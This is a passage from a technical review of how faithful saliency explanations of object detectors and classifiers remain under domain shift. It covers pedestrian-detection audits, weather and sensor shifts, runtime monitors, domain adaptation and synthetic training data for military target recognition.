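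When a detector misses a tank, the analyst can explain a box that scored below the detection threshold, as *DExT* does. Another option is to take a clear image of the tank, add simulated fog in small steps, and make an explanation map at each step until the detection disappears. If the simulated fog resembles real fog, the last few maps would show which evidence the detector was losing.

### The PIE and JAAD audit

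Deletion scores apply a similar test to many images at once. In *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, Florez-Zela (2026) used them to check whether explanations of one detector are equally faithful on two driving-video datasets, PIE and JAAD. The detector was YOLOv8s, trained on COCO and left unchanged.

Florez-Zela took one frame in ten from each pedestrian's track, ignored pedestrians less than 30 pixels high, and sampled 6,000 examples from each dataset. Even with the confidence threshold lowered to 0.001, the detector found only 4,386 of the examples from PIE and 4,747 of those from JAAD. The audit therefore excludes the 27% of PIE examples and 21% of JAAD examples that the detector missed. Before making any maps, Florez-Zela divided the detected pedestrians in each dataset into three equal groups by confidence and drew 100 from each group,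 for a total of 300 per dataset.

Each explanation covers a crop about three times as wide and three times as high as the pedestrian's box. D-RISE used 2,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid, repeated with five sets of random masks. EigenCAM, which ignores the class and the box, used the last layer before the detector's output stage. Florez-Zela then blacked out the most salient pixels in 25 steps and recorded the response

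f = max over person boxes of IoU with the original box × confidence

The deletion score is the area under this curve, divided by the range of pixels removed but not by the starting strength f0. A lower score means a more faithful explanation. The paper calls this score D-Deletion, although the D-Deletion measure from Andres and colleagues uses a fixed overlap threshold instead of multiplying by the IoU.

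The last column below, which divides the mean D-RISE score by the mean strength, suggests that confident detections do not get worse explanations, although the raw scores seem to show that they do.

| Dataset and confidence group | Mean strength f0 | Mean deletion score | Score divided by strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIE, low | 0.338 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| PIE, middle | 0.577 | 0.125 | 0.22 |
| PIE, high | 0.742 | 0.200 | 0.27 |
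| JAAD, low | 0.229 | 0.039 | 0.17 |
| JAAD, middle | 0.434 | 0.063 | 0.15 |
| JAAD, high | 0.742 | 0.161 | 0.22 |

In PIE, the deletion score more than doubles from the low group to the high group, but the ratio barely changes, as expected if the score mostly reflects detection strength. The rank correlation between deletion score and detection strength was 0.70 in PIE, 0.82 in JAAD and 0.76 over all the pedestrians. It was 0.74 for EigenCAM, so the score's dependence on detection strength comes more from the test than from D-RISE.

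Grouping detections by their confidence in the full frame doesn't remove the effect. Within the low-confidence groups, full-frame confidence had almost no correlation with the deletion score, while f0 still correlated with it at 0.73 in PIE and 0.80 in JAAD. The crop changes the detection, as JAAD's low-confidence group shows: the pedestrians' full-frame confidence was at most about 0.164, but their mean strength in the crop was 0.229.

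### Matching detections by strength

Florez-Zela therefore compared only detections of similar strength. The matching has three steps:

1. Run the detector on each unaltered crop and record f0.
2. Sort the pedestrians from both datasets into five bins of f0, each 0.2 wide.
3. Within each bin, subtract the mean deletion score in JAAD from the mean in PIE.

| Strength f0 | Pedestrians, PIE and JAAD | Mean f0, PIE and JAAD | Gap with D-RISE | Gap with EigenCAM |
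|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 30 and 76 | 0.089 and 0.059 | 0.005 | 0.022 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 47 and 40 | 0.304 and 0.317 | 0.034 | −0.003 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 69 and 61 | 0.510 and 0.503 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 122 and 81 | 0.712 and 0.706 | 0.048 | 0.061 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 32 and 42 | 0.834 and 0.845 | 0.011 | −0.008 |

With D-RISE, the gaps of 0.034 to 0.048 in the three middle bins are statistically significant after a correction for testing several bins. If we pick one pedestrian from each dataset in one of these bins, the PIE pedestrian has the higher score about 70% of the time. The remaining differences in detection strength are too small to explain the gaps. Between 0.2 and 0.4, the PIE detections were slightly weaker, which should have lowered their scores. The gaps also persisted when Florez-Zela divided each score by f0.

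None of the EigenCAM gaps is significant. Its scores vary so much that the confidence interval for the largest gap runs from 0.002 to 0.120. EigenCAM was much less faithful overall, with a mean deletion score of 0.350, compared with 0.112 for D-RISE on the same 600 pedestrians. The mean strength of these detections was about 0.51, so on average a detection kept about two-thirds of its strength while the software removed the pixels EigenCAM ranked highest, and about a fifth when the software used D-RISE's ranking.

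### What the gap means

Florez-Zela concludes that faithfulness depends on the domain. The scores differ at matched strength, but they could differ even if the maps are equally good in PIE. If the detector uses more parts of a pedestrian in PIE, the detection will survive more deletion even when the map is perfect. A second person nearby could also keep the response high, because the formula accepts any person box that overlaps the original one. Pedestrian size, lighting and how much of each person is hidden may also differ, and Florez-Zela had too few examples to control for them.

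Scoring a random map on both datasets would be one way to check this. If its scores differed as much as D-RISE's, the cause would be the images or the detector, not the explanations. EigenCAM provides weak evidence for this, since its gaps between 0.4 and 0.8 are about as large as D-RISE's, but its gaps are too uncertain to settle the question.

The detector was trained on COCO, so PIE and JAAD are both deployment domains. The audit compares them with each other and doesn't measure how much faithfulness was lost outside the training domain. Measuring that would require running the same test on COCO images. The audit also covers only one detector and no military imagery. The crop removes everything more than one box-width from the pedestrian, and in target recognition that area might contain a shortcut such as a marker post on a test range. Several of the 300 examples may show the same person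 in different frames, which would make the confidence intervals too narrow.

The paper also gives inconsistent limits for deletion, with up to half of the crop's pixels removed according to the text but a limit of 0.3 in the table of settings. Suppose a detection with a strength of 0.8 fades linearly to zero as the first 10% of the pixels are removed. Its score would be 0.08 with a limit of 0.5 and 0.13 with a limit of 0.3. The comparison between PIE and JAAD still holds if both used the same limit, but the absolute scores can't be reliably compared with those of another study until the correct limit is known.

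### The same confusion in other studies of shift

Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, did include the original domain, but they didn't match detections by strength. They used VPS, which picks the most informative regions one at a time, to explain Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects named in text. They then tried their own method, which also favors regions where the network's response stays stable when its weights change slightly. The test images were COCO pictures, COCO pictures that had been blurred, rotated or otherwise altered, small pictures from CIFAR-100, and plant and animal photographs from iNaturalist.

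| Test images | Insertion, VPS | Deletion, VPS | Insertion, new method | Deletion, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.351 | 0.073 | 0.373 | 0.126 |
| Altered COCO | 0.044 | 0.030 | 0.088 | 0.026 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.086 | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.105 |
| iNaturalist | 0.095 | 0.035 | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Gupta and colleagues say that existing methods degrade severely under shift, but their results for VPS and for a bird classifier don't show that the maps became less faithful. On the altered pictures, VPS's insertion score fell by 88%, but its deletion score also fell, by 59%, and a lower deletion score is supposed to mean a better map. Weaker detections would lower both scores, as with the tank in haze. Both scores also fell when they moved the bird classifier from its own test set to another collection of North American birds, insertion from 0.725 to 0.523 and deletion from 0.027 to 0.017.

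Comparing the two methods on the same images is sounder, because the detector and its starting strengths are the same for both. On the altered pictures, the new method doubled the insertion score and slightly improved the deletion score. On CIFAR-100, it improved the insertion score but made the deletion score almost four times worse. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the balance between insertion and deletion still needs work.

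### Changing the background of a classifier's image

Adhikari and colleagues changed only the surroundings and kept the object, so they could check whether attribution to the background changed as it should. They measured the background's share of each map:

context share = saliency outside the object's outline / all saliency

The first set has 3,602 photographs in nine broad classes. Their backgrounds were replaced with plain black or with the background from a picture of the same class, a random class or the next class in the list. The second set has 10,149 photographs with fog, snow, motion blur, noise or pixelation applied to the background. The researchers tested five classifiers and made saliency maps with methods such as Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM and guided backpropagation.

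Replacing the background reduced ResNet-50's accuracy more than corrupting it did. Accuracy was 95.9% on the original pictures and fell by an average of 10.0 points with new backgrounds and 2.5 points with corrupted ones. It was lowest, at 82.1%, when the background came from the next class. For target recognition, this suggests that moving from grassland to a town may matter more than fog over the same grassland. However, the objects in these tests stayed sharp, while real fog would also obscure the vehicle.

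The maps were less informative than the accuracy figures. Among the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly, the context share stayed about the same whichever background was behind the object. That could be right, since the network may have relied on the object in these pictures all along. But the share stayed above 30% even when the background was completely black. Filling the background with noise or a uniform average value gave similar results, on convolutional networks and on a transformer. Some of this may be saliency spilling over the object's edge in coarse maps, and a black surround can help a network by making the outline clearer. Still, an analyst who saw a context share of 30% on a normal photograph could not conclude that the network used the background. The analyst would do better to make a second map with the background blanked out and look at the difference.

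Object size made little difference to the context share, although an evenly spread saliency map would give small objects a much larger share. Training data seemed to matter more. A ResNet-50 trained only on the nine-class data had a context share above 60% and lost 14.9 points of accuracy when the background changed. The version trained on the full ImageNet collection had a context share below 40% and lost 10.0 points. Adhikari and colleagues infer that networks trained on more data depend less on context, but their own table includes a counterexample: EfficientNet was trained on an even larger collection and lost 15.0 points, the most of the five networks.

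### Satellite detectors in other climates

Explanation studies rarely say how large a shift their images represent, so it helps to know how much accuracy detectors lose between real locations. Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors under Real-World Distribution Shifts in Satellite Imagery*, built a set of tests called RWDS for this purpose. One of them sorts satellite images with a resolution of 0.3 metres into tropical, dry and temperate zones and keeps the 16 object classes that are common in all three. They trained six detectors, from Faster R-CNN to Grounding DINO, and measured the loss as

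loss = 100 × (mAP within the zone − mAP across zones) / mAP within the zone

where mAP is mean average precision.

| Target zone | Loss after training on one zone | Loss after training on two other zones |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical | 36–49% | 24–39% |
| Dry | 7–25% | 6–19% |
| Temperate | 41–56% | 29–47% |

These are relative losses from a low starting point. The precision of Grounding DINO, the most accurate detector, fell from 13.1% to 7.1% in the temperate zone. The small losses in the dry zone may have less to do with its landscape than with the amount of data. Its training set has 43,000 labelled objects, compared with 117,000 and 125,000 in the other two zones, so a detector trained there has a smaller advantage when tested there. Training on two zones increases both the variety and the number of examples, and the results don't show which helped.

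The losses were larger in images of disasters, where the detectors had to find buildings and mark them as damaged or undamaged. The detectors lost 51% to 93% of their precision when moved between floods in India and the United States, and 53% to 86% when moved between hurricanes in North America, even though the hurricane regions are much closer together.

Al-Emadi and colleagues classified the errors of three detectors trained on the tropical zone and tested on the dry one, though they made no saliency maps. Most of the loss came from assigning the wrong class. For Grounding DINO and GLIP, the next most common error was reporting background as an object; for Faster R-CNN, it was missing the object. An ordinary saliency map could help explain wrong classes and false detections, but not missed objects. Many studies explain only correct detections, which would leave out all three kinds of error.

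### Fog, night, infrared, sonar and drones

Detectors also lose accuracy in some kinds of bad weather. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compared four detectors on driving scenes. Fog did little harm to any of them. Rain lowered precision by 19% for Faster R-CNN, 24% for YOLO11m, 29% for YOLOv8n and 35% for DETR, and snow lowered it by 16% to 24%. Night was the worst condition for all four, whereas Miller and colleagues had found almost no extra misses in dark photographs.

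No one appears to have measured how faithful detector maps are in fog, infrared or sonar when the detector has not been retrained on such images. Most of the evidence consists of examples that researchers judged by eye, and the same map can easily be read in two ways. In *A Comparative Study of YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 Performance in Underwater Vision Tasks* (2025), Grad-CAM maps of coral images highlighted areas not directly linked to the coral, and the paper concludes that the detectors use spurious features. For fish images, the maps were inconsistent with the good accuracy scores, but the paper attributes this to a problem with Grad-CAM. Either explanation could be right in both cases. Covering the highlighted water and running the detector again would have helped a lot in deciding between them.

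The infrared findings come from language models that accept images. A correct reading of an infrared image should depend on relative heat, such as a warm engine against cool ground. *Right Answer, Wrong Heat* (2026) found that the explanations for many correct answers instead cited cues such as shape or the reflection of headlights. When the researchers replaced the infrared image with a version translated to look like an ordinary photograph, the explanations mentioned heat even less, but accuracy barely changed. The evidence behind a model's answers can apparently change with little effect on accuracy. However, these are written explanations, and a model may write about headlights while its answer depends on heat.

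A detector trained on sonar images may have learned a shortcut. In *On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery*, El-Mihoub, El Gadi and colleagues (2024) trained DETR on images of household objects in a water tank. In one image, the detector found a tyre and a propeller but missed a chain above the tyre. The researchers picked a point on the chain and displayed which other parts of the image DETR's encoder linked to it, a method that works even for objects the detector misses. The point was strongly linked to the tyre. The researchers suspect that the objects stayed in one arrangement throughout the recording, so DETR learned where they lie relative to each other. Moving the chain away from the tyre would test this, but they show only this one case.

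They also compared these images, which had been enhanced and corrected for distortion, with raw sonar images from a lake. DETR's mean average precision was 86.9% on the enhanced images and 5.8% on the raw ones, while YOLOv8's was 97.1% and 80.8%. The two sets also differ in their objects, water and sonar equipment, so enhancement isn't the only possible reason for the gap. Brightening the raw images with a logarithmic transformation raised YOLOv8's score only to 82.6%, but it made the detections easier for a person to check. In raw sonar, even a faithful map may highlight a shape that the operator can't recognise.

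Researchers have done more work on overhead views. *Explainable AI for Earth Observation* lists several studies that apply Grad-CAM or SHAP to detectors on drone and satellite images, and nearly all of these images are optical. Some of the studies use the resulting explanation maps to choose training data or to steer the detector towards the object. The survey reports no study that tested whether the maps stay faithful from one region to another.

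### Can a change in the maps warn of a shift?

Labels usually arrive long after the images, if at all, so it would be useful to detect a shift from the heat maps alone. The best published figures come from simulated driving. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) retested ThirdEye, a monitor that turns each frame's heat map into a single number and raises an alarm when the number is unusually high. The network steered a car around a track and had been trained only in sunny weather. The test set contained 265 failures, which occurred either in rain, snow, fog or darkness, or when the researchers deliberately used a faulty network. The monitors had to raise an alarm one to three seconds before the car left the track.

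The paper compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, which measures how badly a second network reconstructs the camera image, and with ensembles, which measure how much several copies of the steering network disagree.

| Monitor | Share of failures predicted | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye (heat maps) | 88% | 24% |
| SelfOracle (reconstruction) | 79% | 60% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 94% | 78% |
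| Ensemble of 50 networks | 94% | 96% |

The heat maps did help predict failures, since ThirdEye predicted more of them than SelfOracle, but three out of four of its alarms were false. It did worse in mild rain, fog and snow, where it predicted 75% of failures with about seven false alarms for every correct one. Its threshold allowed for false alarms in 5% of time windows under normal conditions. With one-second windows, that is three false alarms a minute, so an operator would soon switch ThirdEye off.

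The comparison isn't entirely even. The ensembles required newly trained steering networks, while ThirdEye monitored the original ones. The researchers also chose each monitor's threshold based on its results on the same failures. A steering network gives one output per frame, whereas a detector may return dozens of boxes, each with its own map.

*Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) reported a more favourable result for saliency maps. A second network learned to predict a steering network's errors, and it did so better from saliency maps than from the camera images. But such a predictor has to learn from known errors, so it may miss failures caused by conditions that nobody has recorded yet.

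Monitors that use no maps are a strong baseline for those that do. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) recorded which neurons were active for each class during training and raised an alarm at unfamiliar patterns. When the data had not shifted, its monitor flagged 4.58% of traffic sign images, and the classifier had misclassified 54.54% of those.

*Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) looks for shifts in a stream of images rather than errors in single images. Its martingale behaves like the winnings of a gambler who bets at fair odds that the data have changed. If nothing has changed, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, the monitor's alarm threshold. In 100 flight-simulator trials for each kind of shift, the monitor gave no false alarms and missed no shifts. It also distinguished a failing sensor from a new environment,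 which helps the user decide whether to clean the lens or collect new training data.

No published study seems to give detection and false-alarm rates for a shift alarm based on an object detector's maps, in target recognition or elsewhere. There are reasons to expect errors from such an alarm. Bright snow can change a map even if the detector uses the same evidence as before, which would cause false alarms. The alarm could also miss a shift to a steeper viewing angle, because a map may stay on the vehicle while the detector misidentifies it. Missed objects produce no maps, so an alarm that averages over detections could fail to go off as the detector misses more objects.

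A simpler alarm could monitor the detector's confidence instead of its explanation maps. Florez-Zela's deletion scores rose and fell with f0, so an alarm based on them might detect little more than a change in confidence, while requiring thousands of extra detector runs per object. A map-based alarm would be worth having only if it caught shifts that left the detector's confidence unchanged. To test this, researchers could set both alarms to the same false-alarm rate on held-out images from the training domain and count how many new scenes each one flags.

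## Domain adaptation and synthetic training data

A detector that fails in new conditions usually needs new training images. Developers can use domain adaptation when they have plenty of images from those conditions but no labels for them, and synthetic images when they have no images of a vehicle from the angle that matters. Both can raise accuracy considerably, but higher accuracy doesn't show what the detector now relies on.

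### Feature alignment

*Align and Distill* (Kay, Haucke and colleagues, 2024) describes feature alignment and self-training as two main ways of adapting a detector without labels. Many methods combine them.

Adversarial alignment, the most common form, adds a small network called a domain classifier, D. It receives the detector's internal features F(x) and guesses whether image x came from the training domain (y = 0) or the deployment domain (y = 1). Its loss is

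L_dom = − average of [ y log D(F(x)) + (1 − y) log(1 − D(F(x))) ]

The domain classifier learns to make this loss small, while the detector's feature layers learn to make it large, so that features from the two domains become hard to tell apart. At the same time, the detector learns from the labelled images in the usual way. The total loss is

L = L_det + λ L_dom

where L_det is the detection loss and λ sets the strength of the alignment. A gradient reversal layer between the features and the domain classifier makes the two learn in opposite directions. It passes the features forward unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. Suppose that, for one feature, the gradient of the detection loss is 0.05 and that of the domain loss is 0.3. With λ = 0.1, the feature layers receive 0.05 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.02. Detection still determines the direction of the change, but alignment has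 cancelled more than half of it.

### Self-training with a teacher

Self-training uses two copies of the detector. The student learns from labelled images of the training domain and from the teacher's predictions on unlabelled images of the deployment domain. After each step, the teacher's weights θ move slightly towards the student's:

θ_teacher ← α θ_teacher + (1 − α) θ_student

If α is 0.999, the teacher's initial weights still make up 37% of the average after 1,000 steps. The teacher receives a lightly altered image and the student a heavily altered version of it, so the student has to match the teacher's output from a harder image. Many methods use only the teacher's high-confidence boxes as labels. Kay and colleagues' ALDI++ instead uses the teacher's raw scores, so it needs no confidence threshold.

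Kay and colleagues' adaptation method, ALDI++, beat the previous best by 3.5 points of average precision when adapting detectors from clear to foggy street scenes. They also found that earlier papers had overstated the benefits of adaptation by comparing adapted detectors with weak baselines. An unadapted detector given the same architecture and training settings outperformed many adapted ones. When adapting from video-game images to real streets, only ALDI++ beat this baseline.

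### Why the detector may keep using the background

Neither method controls which pixels the detector uses. Suppose a detector recognises tanks partly by the dirt road beneath them, and developers use alignment to adapt it to fog on the same test range. Roads are equally common in both sets of images, so once the "road" feature responds as strongly in fog as in clear air, the domain classifier can't use it to tell the two sets apart, and alignment doesn't remove it. The detector may even become more accurate because it now recognises foggy roads. If the new images show snow and no roads, alignment does penalise the feature. But the network can either suppress the feature or make it respond to something as common in the snow images as roads were in the originals, such as a line of trees.

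A teacher model passes on its shortcuts through its labels. If it detects tanks only on roads, the student can use either the tank or the road to reproduce the teacher's boxes. With a confidence threshold, any tank the teacher misses counts as background, so the student also learns to ignore tanks away from roads.

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2025), in *Mitigating Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection using Mask Pooling*, measured how much an adapted detector depends on the scene by cutting the vehicles and people out of street images and placing them on random backgrounds. They compared ALDI++, an adapted detector trained on labelled Cityscapes images and unlabelled foggy ones, with an unadapted detector of the same architecture. The table gives mean average precision at an IoU of 0.5.

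| Test images | Unadapted | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 65.4% | 70.1% |
| Cityscapes, foggy | 53.8% | 67.6% |
| Foggy objects on random backgrounds | 26.3% | 38.4% |
| KITTI, another set of street scenes | 44.7% | 48.0% |
| KITTI objects on random backgrounds | 31.3% | 31.7% |

Adaptation raised precision in fog by almost 14 points. When the street behind the foggy objects was removed, the adapted detector lost 29 points, slightly more than the unadapted one, but a smaller share of its precision (43% against 51%). Much of the detector's dependence on the background therefore remained after adaptation, though these figures don't show that adaptation made it worse. On KITTI, the adapted detector's lead almost disappeared with random backgrounds.

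Some of the loss may come from the editing, since a hazy car looks odd on a clear background. The two detectors were also trained with different settings, a problem Kay and colleagues warn about.

Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation*, had earlier tested how much a detector relies on the background by setting its activations over one kind of background to zero and counting the objects it then missed. In one example, zeroing the activations over the road lowered the share of cars found from 76% to 65%. They report that a detector adapted with ALDI++ had stronger links between objects and background than the unadapted detector, and suggest that it used the surroundings more because fog obscured the objects. However, roads fill much of a street image, so zeroing the activations there may also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to its use of the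 road as evidence for cars.

They then trained an ordinary detector on clear images with random pieces blanked out. Its precision in fog rose from 51.2% to 53.6%, and its links to the background weakened. Accuracy in fog can evidently improve whether a detector comes to rely more or less on the background.

### Explanations before and after adaptation

Zunino, Bargal and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep Classification Models for Domain Generalization*, compared two classifiers' saliency maps on photographs that only the second classified correctly. The first was trained on computer graphics alone, and the second was adapted with a method that also aligned its features with those of photographs. In one example, an aeroplane's metallic surface had led the unadapted classifier to call it a motorcycle, whereas the adapted classifier's map highlighted the wings.

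This is a plausible account of why adaptation helped, but it rests on three photographs chosen because adaptation had corrected the answer. In the aeroplane example, the first map also seems to be for the class "motorcycle" and the second for "aeroplane", so the maps could differ even if the network had not changed. Zunino and colleagues didn't cover the wings to check whether the second network's answer depended on them.

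In another experiment, they trained a network to tell graphics from photographs, the same task a domain classifier performs. According to its saliency maps, the network used plain white backgrounds as evidence for graphics and busy backgrounds as evidence for photographs. Aligning these two domains would therefore probably make a detector rely less on background features. The effect might be weaker if the two sets of images had similar scenery.

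Zunino and colleagues then trained a classifier to use the object. Every few epochs, their method does the following for each labelled image:

1. Make a saliency map for the correct class.
2. Check whether its most salient point lies inside the object's outline.
3. If it does, keep the activations of one layer only where the map is above zero.
4. If it doesn't, keep them only inside the outline.
5. Update the weights from the masked activations.

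The method needs outlines during training but not in use. It also needs no images from the deployment domain, so it prepares a network for unknown conditions rather than adapting it to known ones. Zunino and colleagues trained on COCO photographs and report better results on six unfamiliar kinds of image, including sketches and paintings, with no noticeable loss on photographs. These results suggest that the network learned something useful, but the improved maps are weaker evidence of this because the training procedure was designed to produce them.

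No detector study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have both compared saliency maps before and after adaptation and tested whether the maps were faithful. *ALDI-ray* (Heidari, Wang and Zuo, 2025) reports its results as adaptation studies usually do. It used ALDI++ with alignment switched off to adapt detectors between three sets of baggage X-rays, and average precision rose from 40.2% for a plain Faster R-CNN to 56.4%. The paper includes pictures of the detected items but no saliency maps, so it doesn't show whether the detector recognises a knife by its blade or by what usually lies around it.

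The missing experiment could start with a detector trained on labelled summer images of tanks. Researchers would adapt one copy to unlabelled snow images by alignment and another by self-training, and give a third, unadapted copy the same image alterations and training time. They would then use saliency maps to explain the detections of tanks that all three copies find in snow with similar confidence, and check the maps by covering the vehicle and its surroundings in turn. Saliency maps would be more convenient than concept vectors, which would need refitting for every copy. Training each detector several times would show how much the evidence it uses varies by chance.

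The tanks that only the adapted detectors find matter most because they account for the improvement. For these tanks, the researchers could explain the unadapted detector's best box below the detection threshold.

### Editing synthetic vehicles for an infrared detector

Developers can also use explanations to decide what to change in the training data. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024) did this in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, using the DSIAC ATR dataset, a US Army collection of infrared and visible-light video. They used night-time infrared images of eight vehicle classes at distances of 1,000 to 2,000 metres, and fine-tuned a YOLOv8 detector pretrained on COCO.

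The vehicles drive in circles, and neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so Mital and colleagues split the images by orientation instead of at random. The real training images had vehicles oriented within 20 degrees of 0 or 180 degrees, and the test images had them within 20 degrees of 90 or 270. Synthetic images made from 3D models in a game engine covered the missing orientations.

Their procedure has six steps:

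1. Train the detector on real and synthetic images.
2. Test it, and stop if it is accurate enough.
3. Choose two vehicle classes that it often confuses.
4. Compare saliency maps for correct classifications of each class with maps for the confusion between them.
5. Edit the 3D models.
6. Render new synthetic images and return to step 1.

The software made each image's SHAP map by hiding random parts of the vehicle's box 1,000 times and recording the effect on the class score. Mital and colleagues then averaged the maps over vehicles at similar orientations. They called a region "common" if it was salient both when the detector mistook the vehicle for another class and when it correctly classified vehicles of that other class, and "unique" if it was salient only in correct classifications of the vehicle's true class. The operator could make the synthetic vehicle's unique features more prominent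 or its common features less so.

They made one edit of each kind. The detector had mistaken an SUV for a BTR-70 personnel carrier 57 times. In these errors, the maps highlighted the SUV's hot bonnet, which resembled the BTR-70's exhaust, whereas in correct classifications they highlighted the SUV's rear. The synthetic SUV had shiny reflections that the real one lacked, so the researchers made its surface less smooth, and these errors fell to 24. In another 66 cases, the detector had mistaken the ZSU-23 air defence vehicle for a BTR-70, apparently because of its hot engine panel. The researchers made the synthetic panel much darker than the real one, which made the images less realistic but reduced these errors.

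The table shows the mean average precision for three sizes of YOLOv8, averaged over several training runs.

| Training data | Nano | Small | Extra large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 90.0% | – | – |
| Real and original synthetic images | 94.6% | 95.6% | 89.6% |
| With the SUV edit | 95.7% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| With the ZSU-23 edit | 95.7% | 95.8% | 89.9% |
| With both edits | 96.1% | 96.4% | 90.7% |

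The original synthetic images added 4.6 points for the nano detector, and the edits added another 1.5. The maps came from that detector, and the ZSU-23 edit helped the larger detectors by only 0.2 and 0.3 points. The largest detector did worse with both edits than with the SUV edit alone.

Mital and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gains. When they kept the total at 9,000 images, an even mix of real and synthetic images beat real images alone, so the first gain didn't come just from having more data. Two training methods that give difficult examples more weight scored 94.5% and 94.4%, slightly below the original mix, so they did not reproduce the gain from the edits.

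They also report that after training with the original synthetic images, the average share of SHAP values inside the vehicle's box rose from 39% to 54%, and the detector mistook background for a vehicle less often. This is a rare before-and-after comparison on a target detector. But the new images supplied labelled vehicles at the missing orientations, so the comparison doesn't show what adaptation without labels would do.

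### Does the gain show that the maps were faithful?

The gain is some evidence that the maps pointed to parts that mattered, because editing irrelevant parts would probably have been less likely to reduce the chosen confusion. But the experiment didn't compare these edits with edits made without SHAP. Someone who knew only that the detector confused the SUV with the BTR-70 might also have noticed and removed the false reflections. Making a synthetic vehicle more realistic could help even if the map was wrong.

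After Mital and colleagues darkened the engine panel on the left of the ZSU-23, the detector also made fewer errors on images of the vehicle's right side. They suggest that the network's more general features had changed. If so, the edit may have worked for reasons that the map didn't show.

Their theory doesn't explain the ZSU-23 result either. It uses a simple linear classifier, in which the weight of a feature for class k against class k′ is

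w_k ∝ average prominence in class k − average prominence in class k′

Suppose a hot patch has an average prominence of 0.9 in BTR-70 images and 0.8 in ZSU-23 images. Its weight in the BTR-70 score is proportional to the difference, 0.1. If the darkened synthetic images lower the ZSU-23 average to 0.4, the difference rises to 0.5 and the weight grows fivefold. A real ZSU-23 with a hot engine should then look more like a BTR-70, but the detector confused them less. A deep network might have learned to use the vehicle's shape because its heat had become unreliable, a change the linear formula doesn't capture.

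Mital and colleagues also appear to have chosen the edits by studying errors on the same test images they used to measure the gain. Some of the 1.5-point gain may therefore be specific to those images, which have very similar backgrounds.

Darkening the engine panel in the real ZSU-23 images and rerunning the original detector would have tested the map directly. If the panel caused the confusion, the BTR-70 score should fall without retraining. A separate study could test whether the maps help operators by having one group edit the models with real SHAP maps, a second with maps from a different pair of classes, and a third with only the list of errors. Tests on new images would show whether the first group had done better.

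### Synthetic training in radar

SAMPLE is a radar dataset that pairs simulated and measured image chips of ten military vehicle classes. In *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning*, Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories trained six classifiers on the simulated chips and tested them on the measured ones. Accuracy ranged from 87.3% to 94.0%. They then applied nine attribution methods to each network.

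No method was best for every network. One test hid random sets of pixels and measured whether hiding sets with more attribution lowered the class score more. Plain gradients did poorly on all six networks, and deconvolution did well only on the two EfficientNets. Feature ablation, which blanks small squares one at a time, did well on all six, but it had an advantage because the test also alters pixels.

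Most of the networks' maps favoured the vehicle over its shadow. The difference was clear for VGG16, the largest network, and much smaller for MNASNet, one of the smallest. Bauer and colleagues infer that VGG16 relies more on the vehicle, but caution that many methods use a black baseline, which can leave shadows out of the map. They recommend plain gradients, deconvolution and input × gradient for studying shadows. But input × gradient can also leave shadows out, because it multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness, and the other two methods did poorly on faithfulness for most networks. The results are therefore weak evidence that the networks ignore shadows.

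Brightness may also partly explain the preference for the vehicle, because Bauer and colleagues outlined the vehicles with a CFAR method, which detects bright pixels.

Bauer and colleagues didn't train any networks on measured images or report separate results for the simulated chips, so their study doesn't show how synthetic training affects the evidence a network uses. With the paired images, researchers could explain the same network's scores for a simulated chip and its measured counterpart, then remove the highlighted points from each and record how the score changes. If a bright point on the turret mattered only in the simulated chip, developers would know which part of the simulation to correct.

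## Explanations for operators and for safety assessment

The researchers who edited the synthetic SUV could retrain their detector to see whether the errors fell. Safety assessors and operators usually can't check a map this way. If the map misleads them, an assessor may approve a faulty detector, and an operator may confirm the wrong vehicle as a target.

### What each use demands

Developers use explanations to find faults before release, and a map is useful for this if it suggests something worth testing. *ATRACT* (2026), which describes a robotic system for assessing casualties remotely, gives a typical example. Grad-CAM maps of a small convolutional network highlighted the raised hand in cases of head injury, but in cases of arm injury they also highlighted parts of the background. The developers could cover that background and run the network again, losing only a little time if the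 map was wrong. Developers can also look for patterns across many detections, as Petsiuk and colleagues did when they averaged their maps of snowboards separately for small, medium and large detections. Doing the same for tanks might show whether a detector relies more on the surroundings when the tank is far away.

A safety assessment needs evidence for a general claim, such as "this detector does not depend on the background in woodland or snow", and a few convincing maps can't provide it. The assessor needs a sample that includes false detections and missed objects, a measured error rate for the explanation method, and maps from the exact version of the detector that will enter service. The assessor must also repeat the tests for each set of conditions, since the PIE and JAAD audit found different deletion scores for one detector on two datasets, even at equal detection strength.

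Current assurance work doesn't necessarily include explanations. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (UDT, 2026), the outline of a talk by a Thales safety engineer, describes a framework that follows AMLAS, a published method for building a safety argument for machine learning. The framework is stricter when humans have less control, and it covers both malfunctions and use in unsuitable environments. The safety mechanisms it lists are health monitoring, watchdogs (which check that the system is still running properly) and fault tolerance. Explanations could add evidence about whether a detector passed its tests by using a shortcut.

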